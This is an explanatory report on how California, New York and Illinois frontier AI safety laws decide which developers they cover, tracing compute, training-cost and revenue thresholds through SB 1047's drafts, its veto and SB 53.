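# Which developers US state frontier AI laws cover: the revenue, compute and in-state tests

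## How a state law selects the AI developers it covers

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that puts safety duties on the developers of "frontier" AI models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws covers every company that builds AI. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier," according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). They acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

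Which companies a state frontier AI law covers is less settled than it looks from the statutes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of companies among the design decisions California faces at the start of implementation.

All three laws first apply a compute test, based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) is a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. The laws then apply a revenue test. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under the same control) had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every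 frontier developer is covered, but large ones have more obligations. In California, most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

The laws differ on the in-state link, the connection to the state that a law or a court requires. The phrase "doing business" in the state is shorthand for this link and appears in none of the three definitions of a developer. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the whole act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. SB 53 has no such clause. Neither does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), but it bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without first filing a disclosure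 statement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's clause could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade between states. Even when a law names no link, a court still needs jurisdiction over the company.

Covered developers mostly have to publish and report information. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, including basics such as the release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains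 how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large developer's transparency reports must summarize its risk assessments. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, but its framework and audit duties begin only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In California, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. The penalty clause of California's law, SB 53, does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under it.

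### Counting the operations

The amount of arithmetic used to train a model, called training compute, is an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is. The case for using it is that the alternatives are worse. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and that outsiders can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a compute test falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply. But training methods keep improving, so a given level of ability takes less compute every year, and a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models.

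The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. The laws count only the total, so a small cluster running for a year and a large one running for a month can end up with the same number.) For language models, a short formula gives a usable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

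Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 of them, one multiplication and one addition. Training then runs backward through the network to work out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model, explains that this backward pass takes about twice as many operations, 4 per parameter, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs.

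The estimate appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, still uses the same factor. European regulators in effect use it too. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an official example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, the same figure the formula gives.

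Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

That is about an eighth of the way to the line, so the developer is not a frontier developer on account of this model. Now take 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (42 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26

This model is over, by less than 1%.

The formula counts only active parameters, which are those the model uses to process a given token. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them per token counts as a 40-billion-parameter model, so total parameter count can be a poor guide to whether a model crosses the threshold.

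The formula also omits the compute used by attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, leaves attention out because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute for the models in that paper. But attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the formula undercounts when a developer trains on very long documents. For a model like the second example, an error of that size is much larger than the margin.

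### Reinforcement learning and outside estimates

Under all three laws, the compute total includes the original training run and any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person, program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

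Training after the original run used to add very little to a model's total compute. Erben and colleagues put one round of later training for Meta's Llama 3, a large 2024 model, at about 1% of the compute for the original run. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they put the later share at about 20%. A share that large can change a developer's legal status. An original run of 8.5 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but if later training makes up a fifth of the total, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the developer is covered. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* found that the compute used for reasoning training had grown roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for original runs, and could soon make up most of the total. That growth can't continue for long, but anyone who applies the formula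 to the original training text alone will still get too low a figure, and probably by a wider margin than a few years ago.

There is also some doubt about which operations count in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many attempts before any parameter changes. Generating them can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to produce each move and 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. They would count both, because the moves depend on the model in training. The state laws include "computing for" reinforcement learning and do not break it down further. The natural reading includes generating the attempts, though a developer near the compute threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

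Outsiders rarely have the numbers needed to calculate a model's training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, no maker of reasoning models except DeepSeek has shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divides up its compute. If a developer publishes its model's parameters, anyone can count them, but the parameter count is only one of the two numbers in the formula. Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips actually achieve. That share is typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training, so a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could take anywhere from 19 to 58 days to reach 10^26 operations. Someone who knew the exact cluster size and run dates could therefore still be wrong by a factor of three. When Erben and colleagues compared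 the hardware method with the formula on 23 estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is close enough to distinguish 10^25 operations from 10^26, but not to settle the second example above.

The laws do little to close this gap. None of the three states requires developers to disclose training compute in their transparency reports. SB 53 does, however, direct California's Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions every year, to favor ones that people other than the developer can verify.

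### Open weights, fine-tuning and distillation

The compute test works best for a company that trains a model from scratch on its own chips and then keeps control of it, but much AI development is done differently.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under all three laws, which define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies and may not know where they are running. Other people now control those copies, but a test based on who trained the model identifies only the original developer. New York's in-state test also becomes harder to apply, because a stranger's copy might be "operating" in the state even if the developer has no connection to it. Free downloads need not bring in any revenue,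 so a developer can release a very capable model and stay well under the $500 million revenue threshold.

When developers fine-tune a model, meaning they train an existing model further, a compute test may instead cover too many of them. Suppose a small firm downloads the 400-billion-parameter model from the second example and trains it a little more on legal documents. The finished model embodies more than 10^26 operations, but the firm supplied almost none of them. If the original developer's compute counts toward the firm's total, a hobbyist with a rented chip could become a frontier developer. If it does not, a firm can substantially alter a frontier model without taking on any obligations. Even fine-tuning that uses little compute can improve a model considerably. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which it raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems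 from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute that had gone into training the model. In the European Union, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for the 400-billion-parameter model would be about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The American state laws contain no such fraction, so whether the original compute counts depends on the wording of their definitions.

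Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with less compute, so a test based on compute can understate what the student can do. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote all 20 trillion tokens of training text for the 100-billion-parameter one, the student's own training would still take 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Writing the text would take the teacher roughly another 1.6 × 10^25, at 2 operations per parameter per token. Even counting both, the total is about 2.8 × 10^25, well below the 10^26 threshold. The teacher's own training, by far the largest use of compute, does not count toward the student's total. New York's original RAISE Act addressed this problem by explicitly covering distilled models. MultiState reports that the final version dropped them, so the act now applies to a distilled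 model only if it passes 10^26 operations, like any other model.

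## 2024: compute and cost tests in California's SB 1047

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on February 7, 2024. It was stricter on developers than SB 53 is now. Under the text the legislature passed in August, a developer had to write a safety protocol before it started training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. These duties applied only to the developer of a "covered model."

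LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. Legislators rewrote the coverage rules at least five times between February and August, but kept the figure of 10^26 operations throughout. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), this figure mirrors the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of models above that threshold to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

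The table starts with the bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It ends with the enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, by then renamed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Version (2024) | Compute test | Training cost | Fine-tuning | Who could change the compute figure |
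|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar performance or general capability | No test | Any modified copy is a "derivative model" | Nobody |
| March 20 | More than 10^26 in 2024, or enough compute to expect the performance of a 2024 model of that size | No test | As in February | Nobody |
| April 8 to May 16 | As in March, but "in 2024" remains only in the performance alternative | No test | As in February | Nobody |
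| June 5 | More than 10^26, with no alternative | More than $100 million | Above 25% of the original compute, the result is no longer a derivative | Nobody |
| June 20 and July 3 | More than 10^26 until 2027 | More than $100 million | 3 × 10^25 or more creates a new covered model | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
| August 22 and enrolled | More than 10^26 until 2027 | More than $100 million | 3 × 10^25 or more, at a cost above $10 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |

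### Cheap models with strong results

The February version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with less compute if they "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare leading models. A model that fell short on a particular benchmark was still covered if its general capability was similar. The bill would therefore have covered a laboratory that matched the performance of a 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the compute, or one that did so by distillation.

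By March 20 the alternative had narrowed. It now applied only if the developer had used enough compute that one could reasonably expect the model to perform at least about as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This test is harder to apply to a distilled model, because the compute used to train it would not by itself lead anyone to expect such good performance.

Because the clause fixed its benchmark at 2024 performance, the alternative would have covered ever smaller training runs as training methods improved. If the compute needed to match a 2024 model halved every year, matching one trained with 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028.

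At first, the compute test also contained the words "in 2024." Read literally, the test meant that a model trained in 2025 could qualify only through its performance, however large it was. In the April 8 text, legislators removed those words from the compute test but kept them in the alternative performance test, where they served a purpose.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared the performance clause would eventually cover smaller models. Wiener responded by removing it. From June 5, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, singled out this change as the one that "severely weakens" it.

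There was a practical case for the removal because the duties began before training, when a developer would have had to forecast the benchmark results of a model that did not exist yet. A developer can plan the number of operations much more reliably. But Mowshowitz was right about the effect. After June 5, the bill could not cover a model, however capable, if its training run was too small or cost too little.

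### Startups and the $100 million test

Until June, the definition did not depend on a company's size or budget, so a startup that trained a model above the compute threshold was in the same position as Google.

The bill exempted developers from most of its duties if they certified, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably exclude the possibility that their model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or cause $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could make this determination before training if it expected the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a plainly harmless model the bill didn't cover or a model that already had the exemption. The February text required developers to check whether they qualified. The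 April 16 text made the check optional and renamed the result a "limited duty exemption."

This would have helped startups well behind the leaders much more than those trying to overtake them, which would have had no equally capable harmless model to cite. A startup trying to overtake the leaders could still have tested its model after training and claimed the exemption then, but until then it would have had to meet all the requirements.

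In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating the exemption. By then, the $100 million test was meant to protect small companies. The committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), cited that figure in arguing that the bill's requirements "are not onerous" and would not impose exorbitant costs on startups.

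The test used the market price of the computing power rather than what the developer paid. A startup training on donated chips, for example, would have had to value the compute at the average price of renting it from a cloud provider. Salaries and data did not count. The June 5 text used prices "at the time of training," and the committee's amendments changed this to the start of training so that a developer could know, before spending the money, whether its model would meet the test. The developer made the estimate, which had to be reasonable.

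At first, the cost test would have excluded very few models that the compute test did not already exclude. Foley & Lardner put the cost of 10^26 operations at approximately $100 million, which was also the bill's cost threshold. The two tests would have diverged as computing got cheaper. If the price halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million, and only runs above 2 × 10^26 would be covered. The dollar threshold would also rise with inflation from 2026. In effect, the cost test was a compute threshold that rose as prices fell, which is the opposite of what the deleted performance clause would have done.

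The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech describes the cost test as designed to exclude models developed by small companies. The test does that only loosely, because it measures the cost of the training run, not the size of the company. A startup with no revenue would have been covered if it spent $150 million on a training run, while one of the largest companies in the world could have trained a $90 million model without the bill imposing any obligations for that model.

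### Companies that fine-tune open weights

The February text treated almost every model built from another model, including modified copies, as a "derivative model." The main duties applied only to a covered model that was "not a derivative model," so a company could download open weights and train them further without taking on those duties, even if it used more compute than the original developer had. The definition of a developer also excluded an "application developer using sourced models."

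Before releasing a covered model without the exemption, the original developer would instead have had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from creating a derivative that caused critical harm. Developers of open-weight models would have struggled to do this.

The California Legislature's June 5 text moved some of the responsibility to companies that fine-tuned models heavily. A fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if fine-tuning it took more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter example in the previous section, which took about 1.01 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold would have been about 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

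A model that no longer counted as a derivative still had to pass the 10^26 and $100 million tests to be covered, but the bill did not specify whether the original developer's operations counted toward the total. If they did not, a company could add 9 × 10^25 operations to someone else's frontier model and have no duties under the bill.

The committee's amendments closed the gap with a fixed threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. Orrick (2024), another law firm, gives the same rule in its July summary of the bill. A fixed number is easier to use, since a fine-tuner often cannot find out how much compute the original developer used. It is also stricter than the percentage rule if training the original model took more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because 3 × 10^25 is then less than a quarter of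 the total. For an original model of 10^27 operations, the percentage rule would have set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times as high.

The committee also rewrote the definition of a developer. The old definition covered a person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, which could include a company that bought a finished one. The new one covered a person who performed the initial training or did enough fine-tuning.

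By August 22, legislators had added a second condition, as the California Legislature's text of that date shows: the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. They put the same $10 million minimum into the definition of a "covered model derivative," the new name for a modified copy that did not count as a model in its own right. At Foley & Lardner's approximate price, this produced three bands:

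- Up to about 10^25 operations ($10 million), the fine-tuned copy was neither a covered model nor, on that ground, a derivative.
- From there to 3 × 10^25 operations (about $30 million), it was a derivative. The fine-tuner had no developer's duties, but the original developer had to take reasonable care that such derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks.
- From 3 × 10^25 operations upward, it was a new covered model and the fine-tuner was its developer.

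Most companies that adapt open models would have fallen well within the lowest band. The August amendment also helped the original developer, because before it, every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative, however little fine-tuning it had received.

Oddly, an exact copy of a covered model counted as a derivative under this wording, but a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $1,000 did not, unless that person also combined it with other software. The original developer still had to describe in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of "post-training modifications," which included fine-tuning at any price and the removal of safeguards.

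All of this applied only if the original model was itself covered. In June 2024 the committee described the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist." By that description, the fine-tuning rule would not have applied to a company fine-tuning the open-weight models available then.

### The power to change the compute figure

Until June, only new legislation could have changed the figure of 10^26. The committee's amendments directed a new Frontier Model Division to update the compute figures for initial training and for fine-tuning by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The enrolled text gave this job to the Government Operations Agency and required a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the result. The agency had to consider the compute used to train models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, any similar federal thresholds,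 and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. If it failed to issue a regulation in time, 10^26 would remain in force.

The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which limited its power to extend the law to more developers. If it had lowered the main compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, the $100 million test would still have excluded a training run of that size, which cost about $50 million at 2024 prices. Lowering the threshold would therefore have brought in hardly any more developers, while raising it would have exempted some. The agency could have done more with fine-tuning, where it could have lowered the threshold to about 10^25 operations before the $10 million minimum limited the effect.

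### Developers based outside California

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter arguing that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener made his clearest statement on out-of-state developers in his reply, a press release of August 21, 2024. He wrote that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered, so they could not avoid complying by relocating.

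SB 1047 defined a developer as any "person" who did the training, and "person" covered individuals, companies and any other nongovernmental organization, wherever they were. This included a private company in Shenzhen but not a government laboratory. Neither the introduced nor the enrolled text limits the bill to developers or models with a link to California, and the definitions in the April, June and August versions mention no such link. The phrase "doing business in California" does not appear in the bill.

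SB 1047's closest thing to a territorial limit is in its definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health "in the state." That wording limits one of the harms developers had to guard against, but doesn't affect who counts as a developer.

The bill's rules for computing clusters also had no location requirement, for either the cluster or the customer. They applied to a "person that operates a computing cluster" with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, who had to identify customers using enough compute to train a covered model. Running at its peak, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

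So Wiener described a narrower bill than the one he had written. Foley & Lardner described a third version. The firm read the July text as focusing on developers that train or provide covered models in California, which is a test of where the activity happens. The differences matter in practice:

| Developer | Words of the bill | Wiener's description | Foley & Lardner's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
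| Trains in Texas, sells everywhere but California, and has no other business there | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Has its headquarters in San Francisco, but trains in Texas and sells only abroad | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Chinese laboratory that posts its weights online and has no customers or offices in California | Covered | Doubtful | Depends on whether a download in California counts as providing the model there |

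Wiener was right in practice that a company could not have escaped the bill by moving its headquarters to Austin, since the text did not exempt companies based outside California. But the bill did not itself require a company to do business in California. Any such requirement would have had to come from the rules on a court's jurisdiction and the constitutional limits on regulating out-of-state companies.

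### Objections to the bill's coverage

Open-source developers worried about the shutdown requirement. In the February text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person," which could be read to include the computers of people who had downloaded the weights. The June 5 text limited the shutdown to computers controlled by the original developer or a cluster operator. The enrolled text limited it to training runs and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. According to the committee's analysis, the models that the open-source community downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch."

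That resolved the shutdown issue but not the larger issue of release. No version of the bill exempted open-weight models, and the enrolled text still prohibited a developer from making a covered model public if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule was harder for open-weight developers to satisfy because they cannot recall a model after release, so they have to assess its risk correctly the first time. The August changes made compliance easier by removing cheaply fine-tuned copies from the definition of a derivative, but kept the prohibition.

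Wiener added in his August press release that the technology industry had also predicted companies would leave the state over California's data privacy law, and that the prediction had not come true. This is a fair answer to the claim about headquarters. A company might still have declined to offer a model in California, but under the bill's text even that would not have ended its obligations.

OpenAI also argued in its letter that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate AI because of its importance to American competitiveness and national security. Wiener answered that he would prefer a federal law too but doubted that Congress would pass one. He argued that testing models for catastrophic risks could only strengthen national security, and noted that former defense officials supported the bill.

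The competitiveness argument reflected a concern about Chinese models. If American developers had to delay or withhold open-weight releases and Chinese developers did not, users could switch to Chinese models. The bill applied the same tests to all developers, but California's attorney general could sue an American company with offices and bank accounts in the state much more easily than a Chinese laboratory with neither. Wiener's reply about national security did not address that difference.

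### Newsom's veto

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's coverage tests. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used, such as whether it operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill would therefore have applied strict rules to a large model even when it was used for something trivial.

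*CalCompute* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, quotes Newsom agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

The criticism that the bill relied on size and cost is accurate for the enrolled version but would have been less accurate in February. The definition then included a performance clause, the part that could cover a small model with dangerous abilities. Wiener removed it in June to reassure people who thought the bill was too broad, and the governor later vetoed the bill partly because it covered too little. The clause would have met only part of that objection because it compared models on general benchmarks. A specialized model that was good at designing pathogens and mediocre at everything else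 would probably have fallen outside every version of the bill.

Newsom's point about use is weaker. Wiener's bill targeted harms such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, where the danger comes from what a model enables someone to do, and a developer often cannot know in advance how its customers will use a general-purpose model. Newsom also did not hold to his objection to compute thresholds. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations but replaces the cost test with a revenue test, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes.

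## 2025: California's SB 53 adds a revenue test

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), their working group's final report, was published on June 17, 2025. It took no position on any bill but devoted a section to how a law should choose the developers it covers.

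They compared four kinds of threshold, each with a precedent in another field of law:

| Threshold based on | Example for AI | Precedent | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Employers with ten or fewer workers are partly exempt from keeping injury logs | Generally undesirable in generic form |
| Cost | Training compute | Air-pollution permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage | Useful as a first filter, but not alone |
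| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit on lead in children's products | Promising, but experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers of open models may not know how many people use them |

Their default advice was to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want to help startups, an exemption based on revenue or head count may be appropriate. If they want to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability, they should look at how models score on tests of that capability.

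Timing also matters, because a developer learns its model's test scores only after training and its number of users only after release. A law can hardly regulate how a developer handles training data if the developer finds out a year later that it is covered. Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a developer is covered. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied, which led to what they call "widespread null compliance."

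They were wary of company-level tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organization could build an influential and potentially risky model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI looked small by measures such as head count. A size test could also cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

Bommasani and colleagues also criticized compute thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute was a convenient measure while better models came from bigger training runs, because regulators could track the chips and energy and roughly predict a model's abilities from what went into it. Bommasani and colleagues saw the link between training compute and ability weakening as developers used more compute after training, to answer questions, and relied more on distillation and machine-written training data. Some commenters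 on their March draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but all acknowledged significant flaws. In the final version, they criticize laws that rely on compute alone more strongly than they did in the draft, and advise lawmakers to include a way to change the measure as well as the threshold.

### The case for regulating companies

Three weeks later, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) went further. They argued that whether a frontier AI law applies to a company should depend more on the company's characteristics than on the properties of any single model.

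Their main evidence against compute tests came from OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 with a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. Its successor, o3-mini, soon matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A law that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered all these models, whatever their size.

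They also doubted that anyone could count training compute consistently. It is unclear whether the total should include work lost when a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, compute used to write artificial training data, or compute used to try a technique that turned out not to help. If a model keeps learning after release, it is also unclear whether everything it does counts as training. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but two states with the same 10^26 threshold might answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in the other.

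A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, at a time when the public relies on developers to do so.

Some risks do not come from any one model. A spy might steal an important algorithm from a poorly guarded company, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation, by contrast, works product by product, because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

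Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. California later chose a revenue test, which can give a different result. A new laboratory that raises $3 billion and spends half of it on research before selling anything would meet their test, but would not be a large frontier developer under SB 53. A software group with $600 million in revenue and a $150 million AI budget would not meet their test, but would be a large frontier developer under SB 53 if it trained even one frontier model. Spending is a better guide to how close a company is to the frontier, while revenue better indicates whether it can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is also easier to establish, because nobody has to decide which salaries and computers count as AI research.

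### The case against

Ball and Ramakrishnan answered two objections. One was that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. They replied that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This is a good answer for well-known companies whose structure regulators can see.

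They had more trouble with the objection that a company test misses dangerous developers behind the frontier. If many small organizations could build models capable of helping with a biological weapon, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the leading companies would still pose special risks and need special rules. Their argument justifies a company test but doesn't explain what to do about everyone else, and they conceded that they had no very good answer. Newsom had raised much the same problem when he vetoed SB 1047.

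They also discussed a hybrid test that would cover a company only if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent more than a set amount each year. They thought this might be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute. California adopted a similar test for a "large frontier developer" two months later, with revenue in place of spending.

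### How the bill changed between July and September

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and the Senate passed it on May 28, according to the bill tracker Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). In July, the bill's short title was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers." CalCompute was a proposed public computing cluster. Wiener then amended the bill to draw on the working group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

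The July 8 text had only a compute test. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. All large developers had the same duties, regardless of revenue.

The revenue test came from the July 16 hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff analysis is *SB 53* (2025). Wiener agreed to amend the bill so that a large developer also needed annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to avoid undue burdens on smaller startups. It took the figure from Anthropic, which had used it that month when describing its proposed transparency law. SB 1047 also had a $100 million test, but it applied to the cost of a training run.

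The committee justified the revenue test by quoting Bommasani and colleagues' conclusion that compute works best as a first filter. But the researchers had criticized compute partly because it is a poor guide to risk, and adding a condition can only reduce the number of developers covered. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still fall below the compute threshold, whatever its developer's revenue. The revenue test was also the kind of company-level test the researchers had warned about, though combining it with compute removed one of their worries, because a supermarket chain that experiments with AI is not covered unless it trains a frontier model.

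The committee's analysis for its September 11 hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that followed. To address opponents' concerns, legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. But they had also created a lower tier for developers that met only the compute test. For a developer with a model above 10^26 operations, the three versions worked out as follows:

| Annual revenue | July 8 text | With the July committee amendments | September text, as enacted |
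|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Full duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $700 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

So the September text was more lenient than the July amendments for companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and stricter for those below $100 million. The lower tier partly addresses the concern about small but capable laboratories, because they still have some duties whatever their revenue.

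Another September change, which attracted less attention but may matter as much, limited the safety framework and transparency reports to models that themselves exceed the compute threshold. These duties therefore didn't apply to a small but capable model like o1-mini, even if a covered company released it. Under the July text, which was close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, one training run above 10^26 operations would have brought nearly all of a company's foundation models under the bill. The company would have had to publish a transparency report for each new one and explain in its safety protocol how it excluded any that posed no material catastrophic risk.

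Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have issued a new definition by regulation from 2027, and the committee expected that it might use model capabilities or financial resources instead of compute. SB 1047 would have let its agency change only the compute figures. The Attorney General could not, however, have added less well-resourced developers or those significantly behind the frontier. If such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal to address it. The September text instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes each year and left the decisions to the legislature.

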